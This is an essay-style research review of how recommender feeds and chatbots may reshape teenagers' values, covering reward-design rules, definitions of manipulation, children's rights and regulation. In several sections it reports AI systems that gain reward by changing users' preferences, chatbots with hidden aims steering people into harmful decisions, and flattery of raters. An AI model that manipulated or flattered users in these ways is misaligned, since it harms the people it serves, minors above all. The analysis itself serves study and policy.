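*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives an example that supports siding with the earlier self. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to agree. Parfit thinks that when he does ask, in middle age, she may feel bound by her promise to the young man she married, who can no longer release her from it. In an everyday version from Carroll and colleagues,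 a woman asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger.

Unlike the nobleman, who already had ideals he could betray, the boy had not yet made up his mind about money, so the feed did not override any commitment of his. Many things people care about at 14 are also things they ought to outgrow.

Asking the later self has a different weakness. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein proposed judging a nudge (a way of presenting choices that steers people without forbidding anything) by whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses an objection that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul raised together. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values, as having a child can. A woman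 can't decide whether to become a mother just by asking which life she would prefer, because her answer may depend on which life she has lived. If a nudge leads to such an experience, the person will approve of it afterwards, but only because it changed the values by which she judges. By this test, a recommender that turned someone into a conspiracy theorist would have done nothing wrong if that person was content with the result.

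Pettigrew, as Carroll and colleagues summarise him, would instead require approval both before and after the nudge. That works well for an adult with settled opinions. But a 14-year-old who has never thought about the matter may have no opinion beforehand, so the test may give no answer at the age when values are forming.

It might still be possible to ask the boy what kind of person he would like to become. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for a new field to study how AI changes preferences, and they want it to include people's preferences about such changes. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has such a preference, which gives others some grounds for helping him quit. The economist David George argued that these second-order preferences can serve as a standard as long as they don't change along with the first-order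 ones. When a person's values change, though, the second-order preferences often change too. Once the boy admires rich people, he will probably also be pleased to be someone who admires them.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew lets every self have a say. The value of an option is a weighted average of how the different selves rate it:

value = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

Suppose three versions of the boy each give two lives a score out of ten (the scores here are invented). At 14, he gives a life built around money 4 and a more varied life 6. The man the feed would produce gives them 9 and 3, and the man who would have grown up without it gives them 3 and 8. With equal weights, the varied life averages 5.67 and the life built around money 5.33. If the man the feed would produce gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the life built around money averages 6.25 and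 the varied life 5. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant advance on the view that nobody can choose rationally between future selves, but they note that it leaves open how to set the weights. The theory also assumes, as the totals for Bob did, that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another.

A person can also come to want less because less is on offer. Jon Elster calls the resulting desires adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People form these preferences without intending to, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are well served. For example, a boy whose feed never shows him marine biology may be satisfied with day trading.

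Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning partly by whether the change reverses. If the fox wants the grapes again once he has a ladder, he had only adapted to being unable to reach them. Someone could test the boy the same way, by widening his feed for a few months and seeing whether his interests widen too. But a locked-in value would survive the wider feed, and so would look like something he had learned. Elster's test is therefore better at identifying tastes that still depend on the feed than at judging whether a lasting one was learned.

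### Eight rules for one boy

An engineer has to answer the question, because training a system requires a score. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's outlooks should determine that score. The table applies them to a simplified version of the boy. At 14 he slightly prefers a varied feed. A year of videos about getting rich would make him money-minded, and he would then enjoy those videos far more than he ever enjoyed variety. With no feed at all, his uncle's example would give him a moderate interest in business by 18.

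| Rule | Whose outlook does the scoring | What the system would do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The boy's, at the moment he watches | Make him money-minded early, then show him videos about money | It gains by changing him |
| Final reward | The boy's at 18, applied to all four years | Make him money-minded by whatever means works | His objections along the way count for nothing |
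| Initial reward | The boy's at 14, applied to all four years | Keep showing the mix he liked at 14, even if it bores him at 18 | Reward lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had at each age with no feed | Show what a boy with a moderate interest in business would like | Someone has to guess who he would have been |
| Constrained real-time reward | The boy's, at the moment he watches, provided the feed doesn't alter how his outlook develops | Show only videos that leave him as he would have been anyway | It excludes anything that might open his eyes |
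| Myopic reward | The boy's now, counting only the next video | Show variety until a video about money holds him longer | It ignores where a run of such videos leads |
| Privileged reward | One outlook that somebody has picked as correct | Serve that outlook, whatever he thinks | Somebody else has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every outlook he could come to have | Act only if all of them rate the result at least as highly as having no feed | A single dissenting outlook can block everything |

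Final reward gives a system the most freedom to change a person's values, though it can sound wise because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. Converting Bob pays off immediately under final reward, rather than only from the third step as under real-time reward, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule. Raters score an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

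Privileged reward works well if someone knows which outlook is right. One candidate is what the boy would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this standard in 2004. But no one can ask that ideal version of the boy what he wants, so an adult would have to answer for him, and might well describe someone much like the adult.

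### Who would he have been without the feed?

Natural shifts reward has an obvious appeal for teenagers, because it lets them grow up. The system scores each video by the outlooks the boy might have had at that age if it had done nothing, weighted by how likely each one was:

score = chance of outlook A without the system × A's rating + chance of outlook B without the system × B's rating + …

Suppose that without a feed, the teenager would have had a 70% chance of being moderately interested in business at 17 and a 30% chance of having no interest. If he would rate a reselling video 2 with that interest and −1 without it, the video scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1), or 1.1. The score doesn't include any enthusiasm the feed creates, so the system gains nothing by creating it.

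Again, it is unclear what "without the system" means. Besides random or chronological posts, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. Half the teenager's friends resell trainers, so a chronological feed of their posts might interest him in money nearly as much as the algorithm did. A rival app might do the same with different videos. Without a phone, his influences would have been his uncle, his school and the television.

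His friends also have feeds. If their talk about money comes partly from what they watch, the app would still influence him through them even if it were taken away from him. A comparison that excluded this influence would need a world in which no teenager has a feed. The nearest real examples are older generations, who had commercial television instead.

Experiments help, but they measure a feed's effect on groups. If researchers could assign feeds at random for four years, they might find that 30 of 100 boys with the feed became money-minded, compared with 20 of 100 without it. That increase of 10 could mean that the feed converted 10 boys and affected nobody else, or that it converted all 30 and put off 20 others who would have become money-minded without it. For any one money-minded boy, the chance that the feed made him so could therefore be anywhere from a third to certainty. Even a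 perfect experiment couldn't tell us what this particular boy would have become, so we couldn't use it to score videos on that basis.

A natural outlook isn't necessarily a good one, either. If the boy's friends despise girls, he may come to despise them too. A feed that led him to think better of girls would move him away from his natural development, and a system under natural shifts reward would score well for pleasing the boy he would otherwise have become. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what should happen if a person would have become more polarised without the recommender. Any answer involves a political judgement, which the word "natural" makes easy to overlook.

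It would be worse to use the boy at 14 as the baseline and count every significant change as harm, because people change anyway, often for the better. It seems defensible to use the natural baseline more modestly, to judge whether the feed changed him but not whether the change was bad. If at 18 he cares more about money than he would have under any of the alternatives (no phone, a rival's app, or his friends' posts in chronological order), it is fair to say the feed changed him.

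### A rule that every possible self would accept

ParetoUD avoids having to choose among the boy's possible selves, because it requires all of them to agree. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if, for every outlook θ the person could come to have,

expected total with the system, scored by θ ≥ expected total without it, scored by θ

If several policies pass, the system picks one that can't be made better by one outlook's standards without becoming worse by another's. Economists call this Pareto efficiency, which gives the rule its name. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing whether a 9 from one self equals a 9 from another, and it leaves no self worse off, by his own standards, than he would be without the system.

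In the following invented scores, zero means exactly as good as having no feed.

| What the feed shows | The boy at 14 | Money-minded at 18 | Moderate at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos about getting rich | −5 | +40 | −10 |
| A varied mix | +10 | −2 | +6 |
| Practical advice on handling money | +2 | +5 | +3 |

Only the practical advice passes. The varied mix fails because one possible self finds it slightly worse than seeing nothing, although the others prefer it to the advice. If we add a fourth possible self, who wishes he had never owned a phone and rates every feed −1, the only policy that passes is to show nothing.

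Carroll and colleagues found that the rule easily blocked useful actions in their own examples. It protects the sceptical Bob from conversion, but it also stops the fitness app from nudging Diana, because her tired self objects. They suggest that if every useful action fails the rule, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

The rule is likely to be strictest for the young, because it gives a veto to every person someone could become, and a 14-year-old could become many more kinds of people than a 50-year-old could. Some of those possible future selves would be dreadful, but they would still have a veto. For example, a 14-year-old could come to hate learning, and that possible self would veto teaching him algebra.

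No school could pass this test, yet most people think schools may teach algebra, so failing it doesn't make an influence wrong. Passing it is better evidence that an influence is acceptable, because it is hard to object to something every possible self would welcome. In a feed aimed at teenagers, help with sleep or practical skills might pass, but not much that affects what they value.

All eight rules rest on the idea that a system does right by satisfying preferences, so long as it picks the right ones. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue instead that preferences are not the most basic thing to respect, and that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should help to set. For example, a tutor has good reason to change what a pupil finds interesting, but a parking app has no good reason to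 change its users' interests. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while using a system, so users may be satisfied because the system respected their preferences or because it taught them to want what it supplied. Telling these apart requires looking at how the system influenced them.

### Can a feed manipulate someone if nobody designed it to?

Influence that is wrong because of how it works is usually called manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues found four ingredients in existing definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each gives a different result when applied to a feed that ranks videos by predicted watch time and was not built to persuade anyone.

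One way to check whether a system has an incentive to change a teenager's values is to draw a diagram of causes, with arrows from the system's choices to the things they affect and from those things to its reward. A video feed has this incentive if a path runs from its choice of video through the teenager's values to later watch time, and training rewards that later watch time. A feed rewarded only for watch time on the next video lacks the incentive. But having an incentive doesn't mean a system manipulates anyone, since it may never act on it, and a system without one could still manipulate someone by accident.

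Carroll, Chan and colleagues judge intent by asking whether one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They also describe a more concrete definition by their co-author Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it and benefits from it. The boy's feed had thousands of other videos to choose from, and it benefits if he becomes money-minded. But a model that predicts only whether he will finish the next clip can't observe or foresee his values, so by this definition it didn't intend to change him.

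The way the company updates its feed complicates that verdict. Engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust the feed, keeping the versions that do better for the business. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that this could favour versions that change people over the long term, even if each version optimises only for the next video. The company would then have in effect selected for a result that the software hadn't predicted and no engineer had foreseen. The philosopher Marcia Baron's account of human manipulators fits this case better. She argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of intending to, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that aims for more watch time, knows that many of its users are 14 and never checks how the feed affects them could meet that description.

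Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change him. The boy knows that an app picks his videos, but he probably doesn't know that the app counted his pause over a pair of trainers, or that other people's habits then led the feed to day trading. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think some covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if he accepts it and coercion if he doesn't. They find it hard to say which kind of ignorance matters, because hardly anyone fully understands a recommender, including its designers.

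Telling people about the influence may not be enough to protect them. People's attitudes shifted just as much when Williams-Ceci and colleagues told them that their writing assistant was biased. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), more covertness generally means more manipulation, but relying on covertness as a measure can sometimes backfire.

A more recent paper, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from that person. This definition fits chatbots that someone has given a secret aim. In an experiment the paper cites, such chatbots steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told what tactics to use. The definition fits a feed less well, because the feed's goal is hardly a secret. If a company announced that its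 feed maximises minutes watched, the boy's evenings would not change.

The remaining criterion is harm. One definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Applying this to the boy raises both earlier problems again, because someone has to decide what would have happened otherwise and whose values determine what "better off" means. But a definition of manipulation that leaves out harm can be too broad. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, which would rule out a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to change what pupils believe about maths. It would also rule out influence that people ask for, as a girl might if she told her feed to get her interested in physics.

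A definition of manipulation that required all four ingredients would exclude most feeds that look only one video ahead, because they lack intent, while one that required only influence would cover what every good teacher does. It seems more useful to judge the company than the software. Carroll, Chan and colleagues insist that attributing intent to an AI system doesn't excuse its designers. A company does something wrong if it could cheaply find out whether its feed changes what 14-year-olds care about and chooses not to look, even if nobody manipulated anyone.

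### The right to an open future

So far, the boy's age has mattered only because his opinions are unsettled. In a 1980 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that childhood also brings special rights, because children hold some adult rights "in trust" until they can use them. A two-month-old can't use the right to walk down a public pavement, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate that right in advance. Likewise, an adult who closes off a child's important choices violates the rights of the person who would later have made them. Feinberg called these rights, taken together, the child's right to an open future.

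In a famous case, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, is puzzled that Feinberg agreed with the decision. Feinberg accepted one judge's view that two more years of school made little difference to the children but might be crucial to the sect's survival. Bandman replies that pupils who leave at 14 may never return, and so may never become engineers or doctors. Bandman thinks freedom from interference is not enough, since a child whom everyone left alone could become a pickpocket, and argues that children have a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment.

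Millum thinks the idea of a right to an open future isn't useful. If the right means keeping as many options open as possible, it is too demanding. Millum imagines a mother who takes a better job in another city, where her musical son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons. She has closed off an option, but it is hard to believe she has violated his rights. If the right means keeping only a reasonable range of options open, someone has to decide which options are reasonable, and the rights adults have don't settle that.

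Millum also argues that a future right doesn't imply a present one. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If a man lends a woman his pen today, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. A small child isn't yet autonomous, so the future adult's right to choose doesn't by itself forbid anyone from choosing for the child today. Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, goes further and argues that the child's interests or other familiar rights can support any justified claim about this right. Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, found no consensus among philosophers even on whether genetic selection for particular traits could wrong the future child.

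Millum's most relevant point for feeds is his distinction between options and preferences. Adults have no right that other people leave their preferences alone. Friends, advertisers and novelists change them all the time. So changing a child's preferences can't violate in advance a right she will have as an adult. The method can still be wrong. Nobody may hypnotise a man out of his taste for whisky without his consent, but anyone may tell him that heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer. Brainwashing wrongs a child because it damages her ability to think for herself. Millum leaves room for other limits, and notes that a parent who raises a child with mistaken values may do as much wrong as one who teaches false beliefs.

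If this is right, the feed that made the boy money-minded didn't close his future. He can still go to university at 18 or 25, but he no longer wants to. A feed could close options by displacing study, as entertainment television seems to have done for Italian children, because poor numeracy rules out jobs whatever a person values. So the idea of an open future is a stronger argument against feeds that displace learning than against feeds that change tastes.

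Still, a 17-year-old's preferences can affect which options stay open to him, since he may be choosing which exams to sit. Changing a young person's values comes closer to closing an option when the decisions that follow are harder to reverse.

### Is openness just another imposed value?

Keeping a child's options open can favour one way of life over others. Some options are available only if a child's parents choose them early. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people it baptised as infants, so a father who refuses to have his baby baptised prevents the child from ever joining. A childhood inside a close religious community also offers things that a person who joins at 30 can't fully have. A feed that introduced every child to every way of life would make such communities harder to sustain, so it would not be neutral towards them. Parents in these communities could fairly object that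 the feed had exposed their children to someone else's ideal of the self-made individual.

Openness is a value, as the objection says, and anyone who defends openness should admit that. But the objection supports parents and communities much more than it supports companies. The Amish parents wanted to pass on a way of life that they shared with their children and would go on sharing. A company that ranks videos by watch time has no way of life to pass on, so stopping it from narrowing a boy's interests doesn't harm any tradition.

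For most purposes, it is also enough that the boy can still notice what has influenced him, question it and give it up, which is a smaller demand than openness. A devout parent and a secular one can both want a company's software to preserve that ability, even if they disagree about how far the same demand should apply to their own teaching.

### What a teenager wants now

Concern for a young person's future self can lead us to overlook what they want now. A 15-year-old who enjoys videos about reselling trainers might ask why the interests of his 30-year-old self should affect what he watches tonight. In the Amish case, Justice William Douglas argued that a 15-year-old girl had a right to be heard about her own schooling because her future was at stake, not her parents'. Millum agrees that older children can make some decisions for themselves, and that this growing autonomy deserves respect.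 He uses Lotz's example of a child of atheists who wants to attend a church meeting. Her parents have reason to let her go because she wants to now, regardless of how it affects her future options.

This is a good argument against letting adults choose everything teenagers watch, but a poor defence of feeds, because a feed mostly responds to behaviour that isn't a request, such as pausing for a few seconds. Respecting teenagers' wishes also doesn't permit anyone to manipulate them. Millum thinks children who can partly think for themselves are owed some of the same protection from manipulation as adults, so taking teenagers seriously gives companies more duties towards them.

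A teenager's present wishes should count for most in choices he can easily reverse, such as which videos to watch tonight, and for less in choices he can't, such as leaving school. His wishes also go out of date. If he says at 15 that he wants to see more about business, a feed that shows it to him matches his wishes. If the feed still relies on that answer when he is 17, it is no longer based on his present wishes, and someone should ask him again.

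## What can designers and lawmakers do, and does it work?

A company can change the score it trains a system on, the videos its feed shows or the way its chatbot talks to teenagers. Lawmakers can require such changes or bar children under a certain age from a service. Few of these measures were designed with lasting values in mind, so most of the evidence concerns hours of use, the number of accounts or results in simulations.

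### Changing what training rewards

A system that gains by changing its users would stop if changing them cost it more than it earned. Micah Carroll and others developed this idea in an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on records of past use to predict how people's preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody had yet released. They then defined a range of safe shifts, such as those that would happen without the system's interference, and penalised the recommender for moving people outside it. In simplified form:

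score = engagement − λ × distance from the safe range

Here λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged.

The penalty has to last as long as the change does. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories earned a system 100 × (H − 2) points over H steps. A single penalty of 1,000 points would deter it over ten steps, when conversion earns 800, but not over 13, when it earns 1,100. A penalty of 100 points for every step that Bob remains a believer would cancel the gain over any number of steps.

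Doing this for a real 14-year-old would be much harder. Engineers would have to estimate how his interests would have developed without the feed, and even a perfect experiment can't reveal that for one boy. They would also have to infer his interests from what he watches, though he could watch fewer videos about money even as he comes to care about it more. And a penalty strict enough to protect Bob might also stop a feed from getting a girl interested in astronomy.

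Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a different remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Under their method, a system isn't penalized for changing a person, but it isn't rewarded for what it gains from the change either. Suppose a reselling video keeps the boy watching for 40 seconds and, by making him keener on money, adds 60 seconds to his viewing over the next month. A football clip keeps him watching for 45 seconds and doesn't change him. A system trained on the month's total would choose the reselling video, because 100 seconds is more than 45. If the engineers leave out the extra viewing that comes from his changed interest, the reselling video counts for only 40 seconds and the system would choose the football clip.

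The boy may still change under Farquhar's method. If the reselling video held him for 50 seconds, the system would show it, and he would become keener on money. The method also wouldn't stop the feedback loops in Jiang and colleagues' model, which need no planning. It would help most with a far-sighted system that has learned to steer people, but no one yet knows whether any real feed has learned to do this.

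Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that companies train chatbots largely on people's ratings of single answers, which miss effects that build up over months. For example, a teenager may give high ratings to a chatbot that lets him explore his identity without being judged, even if he gradually stops trusting his own judgment. The researchers call for training that also considers whole conversations and how people fare over months and years.

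They don't test a method, but explain why one would be difficult to build. Diary and panel studies are hard to run on the scale that training needs. It is also hard to attribute a change to a chatbot when so much else is happening in someone's life, and the evidence usually arrives after the company has built the model. When companies tried to optimise feeds for users' long-term interests, they mostly ended up measuring whether people kept using the product.

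Denton and colleagues also worry about paternalism. What people want now may conflict with what is good for them, and cultures differ on what a good life is. They therefore don't want to replace users' preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. They ask developers to make clear whose welfare a system serves, over what period and according to which values. The last is the hardest for a 14-year-old, because the system may change his values.

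A longer horizon could even make lock-in worse. A chatbot scored on how satisfied the boy is with his life at 20 could raise its score by helping him live well or by influencing what satisfies him. Carroll and colleagues proved that permanently changing a person's outlook can become worthwhile for a system once it looks far enough ahead. A long-horizon score would therefore also need something like the penalty for induced shifts.

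### Changing what the feed shows

If a narrow feed narrows a teenager's interests, a more varied one might widen them. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, tested a version of this idea with electronic music. They recruited 110 adults from Italy, Spain and Portugal, most under 33, who knew little about the genre. For four weeks, they received a three-minute mix every weekday. Half heard many kinds of electronic music, and the other half heard only trance.

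After the four weeks, people were slightly more open to listening to electronic music than at the start. A month later, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Variety had no detectable effect on openness, but it made people more curious. After a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened the playlist to explore the music further, compared with nine in the trance group. But the varied group seemed to like the music less.

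Some of what people learned lasted longer than their openness. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. After hearing the mixes, only about half disagreed, and the figure was much the same a month later. Similarly, the boy might learn from a varied feed what marine biologists do without wanting to become one, which could still help him choose a course.

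The study had no comparison group that went without the music, so something else could have caused the brief rise in openness. Most participants also said at the start that they were fairly open to the genre, which left little room for improvement. The participants were adults who tried a style of music for a month, which is weak evidence of how several years of varied videos would affect a teenager's values.

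A much larger experiment shows how changing a feed can backfire. In spring 2022, one of China's biggest short-video apps had 28 celebrities record short messages telling viewers to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed 200,000 users. For a randomly chosen half, the app ranked these messages higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. An average user receives about 400 videos a day.

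During the campaign week, the group with the boosted messages used the app 14.75% more than the other group late at night, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Only about 18% of the group had received a message, so the effect on those who did was much larger. The researchers estimate that a single reminder to go to sleep nearly doubled a recipient's late-night use that week.

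Luo and colleagues think the feed had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. When these people watched the reminder, the system learned about this interest and adjusted. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games in the group's recommendations was about 4% larger than in the other group, and the share of books was about 2% smaller. The absolute shifts were tiny, with games rising from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%, but that average includes people who never received a reminder.

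Seeing the celebrities may also have made viewers keener on entertainment in general, as advertising can. Luo and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it explains the whole pattern. The kinds of video that gained most in the feed tended to be those celebrity fans already saw a lot of. Viewing of live streams, which the boost didn't affect, stayed the same.

The experiment covered the app's users in general, not just teenagers, and it measured viewing rather than values. Still, its result resembles what Jiang and colleagues found in simulations, where extra variety could uncover whatever a user was most likely to get hooked on. If a company added marine biology to the boy's feed, it might find that he loves sharks and then keep showing him shark videos until two in the morning, which would widen his interests but not help him sleep. The company could try excluding his responses to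 the added videos from the data that update his feed, though Luo and colleagues didn't test that.

Users can also reset their recommendations on TikTok and Instagram. This removes much of what the system has inferred about the boy but doesn't change what he likes. Based on the TikTok research described earlier, his feed could narrow again within about 200 videos if he pauses over the first pair of trainers he sees. A reset is therefore most useful after he has lost interest in trainers.

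EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Switching to one may do little for someone who has used a personalised feed for years, because people on X kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. Starting with one would probably do more for a 13-year-old opening a first account. The feed a child gets by default is therefore likely to matter more than an option in the settings.

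### Changing how a chatbot talks to teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first, encourage them to seek support offline, and neither talk down to them nor treat them as adults. It should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual role play, drugs and eating disorders. The company launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026.

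In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. California passed a law on companion chatbots the same year. It requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. Companies must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material away from minors and have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

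Most of these rules address acute harm, which is a reasonable priority because a child in danger needs help at once, while values take years to form. A few could also affect values. OpenAI's principle about offline support might counter the drift towards confiding in AI that Shi and colleagues found. California's reminders seem less likely to protect against flattery, which swayed people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

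Character.AI's restriction ends both the harms and the benefits of these conversations. The user who tried out new pronouns in a chat and the one who practised talking to a crush would have to do so elsewhere. If they moved to a general chatbot, they might have much the same conversations with fewer limits.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) deals more directly with how teenagers form their views. It examines how a chatbot that can talk like a friend should treat them. Its proposals came from a two-day workshop, a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum, and consultations with experts, companies and young people. Participants agreed on seven limits for users under 18, several of which concern familiar dangers such as romantic role play and self-harm. They also agreed that a chatbot shouldn't agree with teenagers so consistently that it discourages them from reflecting,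 suggest that only it understands them, or use tricks to keep them from leaving.

The case against constant agreement is based on how people learn from each other. When a friend reacts unexpectedly, perhaps by getting angry or laughing, the surprise prompts a teenager to reconsider what he believed or did. A chatbot that always agrees never surprises him like this. Neugnot-Cerioli connects this with children's right to freedom of thought, arguing that young people need disagreement and uncertainty to form and revise their views. If this is right, the main danger of a flattering chatbot is that a teenager keeps the views he already had.

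In one workshop exercise, participants wrote two replies to a girl whose best friend gets jealous when she talks to other people. Both replies advised her to talk calmly and to set a boundary if the jealousy continued. The second also claimed to have been through the same thing at her age, and asked her to come back and report what her friend said. Participants consistently judged the second, more emotional style riskier. A safety check of the advice alone would have passed both replies.

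This is evidence of what experts and companies think, since researchers didn't observe teenagers using either style for months. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that the work doesn't prove anything about long-term outcomes. Participants also disagreed about how much empathy a chatbot should express.

A large field experiment described by Neugnot-Cerioli gives better evidence that a chatbot's design affects people after they stop using it. High school students did better at maths practice with help from GPT-4. When they lost access, those who had used an ordinary chat version did worse, but a version with hints and other safeguards reduced the damage. Mathematical skill is not a value, but researchers could study values with the same kind of experiment. They could give some teenagers a flattering chatbot for a school term and others one that asks questions, take both away, and survey everyone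 a year later.

None of these rules deals with outdated notes about a user. The boy's chatbot could put an expiry date on the note that he wants to work for himself, or check with him before relying on something he said two years ago. Neugnot-Cerioli wants companies to keep as little data about teenagers as possible, to protect their privacy. That would also limit reward lock-in, because a chatbot can't keep acting on an old ambition it has no record of.

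### Restricting what a feed may learn from a child

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which means automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Something counts as an advertisement only if the platform itself is paid to promote it. If a shoe company pays an influencer instead, the ban doesn't cover the resulting video.

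*The DSA's Blind Spot* describes an audit of this gap on TikTok using three pairs of invented users, each a minor and an adult with the same interest. Over ten days, TikTok recommended 7,095 videos to them, and 1,346 contained some form of advertising. The minors received few formal advertisements, and these showed no sign of profiling, so TikTok appeared to be following the law. But promotional videos from influencers and brands did match the minors' interests, and the match was five to eight times as strong as for formal advertisements shown to adults. It was strongest when the creators hadn't disclosed that they were advertising.

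The exact size of that gap is uncertain because there were only six accounts, and identical accounts can receive very different videos. The researchers want the EU to widen its definition of advertising and extend the ban on profiling to match. This would protect the boy from hidden promotions for trainers, but he would still see the many videos on getting rich that nobody was paid to make, because he had paused over similar ones.

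The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors also cover ordinary videos. The Commission advises platforms to give more weight to what children say they want to see than to how they behave. If companies followed this advice, the boy's feed would depend less on pauses he never meant as requests. The feed could still strengthen an interest if he had asked for videos about it.

New York and California passed laws in 2024 against feeds they call addictive. Platforms need a parent's consent to use data about a minor to choose which posts to recommend, but not to show posts from accounts the minor follows. The laws therefore target the part of the lock-in claim that has experimental support, that a feed can change what people think. The results from X suggest that such a rule would work best for children who have never had a personalised feed.

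Even then, the boy would see plenty about reselling, because half his friends resell trainers and he follows them. The law would mainly stop the feed from leading him from his friends' posts to those of strangers who trade for a living. Its effect would also depend on his parents, who could agree to the personalised feed just to end an argument.

### Raising the age limit

Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, the first in the world, took effect in December 2025. Meta has since removed more than 1.5 million Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to children under 16, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The removals show that Meta has enforced the ban to some extent, but the figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using the platforms, because one child can have several accounts or open a new one.

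Surveys of children suggest that the law has reduced account ownership much more than use. Australia's internet regulator surveyed children aged 10 to 15 around the time the ban began and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. Yet 81.5% had used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks. The Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* reports other research in which more than 85% of under-16s continued to use restricted platforms, some through alternative or shared accounts.

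Watching without an account could still weaken a feed's influence. A platform that doesn't recognise a returning viewer has less history to use, though it can respond to what he watches in one sitting. On a shared account, the boy would get a mixture of his own interests and his brother's. None of these surveys measured whether the content children saw became less personalised or their attitudes changed.

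Stan (2026) reports in *Australia's child social media ban is failing. The Senate delayed the fix* that the Australian government wants stronger enforcement, but the Senate delayed its amendments in July. The message-board site Reddit has also challenged the law in the country's highest court, where a government lawyer defended it in November as a modest and justified curb on political expression. Such a ban removes a place where teenagers form political views as well as a system that might distort those views.

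The ban could provide the long-term evidence that research on feeds lacks. Teenagers who turned 16 just before it began could keep their accounts, while slightly younger ones were supposed to lose theirs. Researchers could compare the two groups' values when each reaches 25. But if the ban took feeds away from only one child in ten, the difference between the groups would be about a tenth of the effect on each child who lost them. An effect as large as that of X's algorithm, 0.12 standard deviations, would show up as a difference of only 0.012, and researchers would need more than 100,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

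Britain plans to follow Australia's model from 26 May 2027. According to the UK government's *Childhood first* (2026), the limit will cover platforms that let people see other users' content and have either an endless feed or certain features designed to keep people engaged, such as recommendation algorithms. The government expects these to include YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. In a consultation described in the UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026), nine in ten parents backed a ban, and two thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should be kept off at least some platforms.

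*UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the regulator, Ofcom, has backed four kinds of age check, and that many adults will have to prove their age too. If the checks work better than Australia's, the law will do more to limit early exposure to feeds. But an ordinary chatbot doesn't show people other users' posts, so it doesn't fit the description of the platforms covered. A 14-year-old who loses TikTok might spend some of that time talking to a chatbot.

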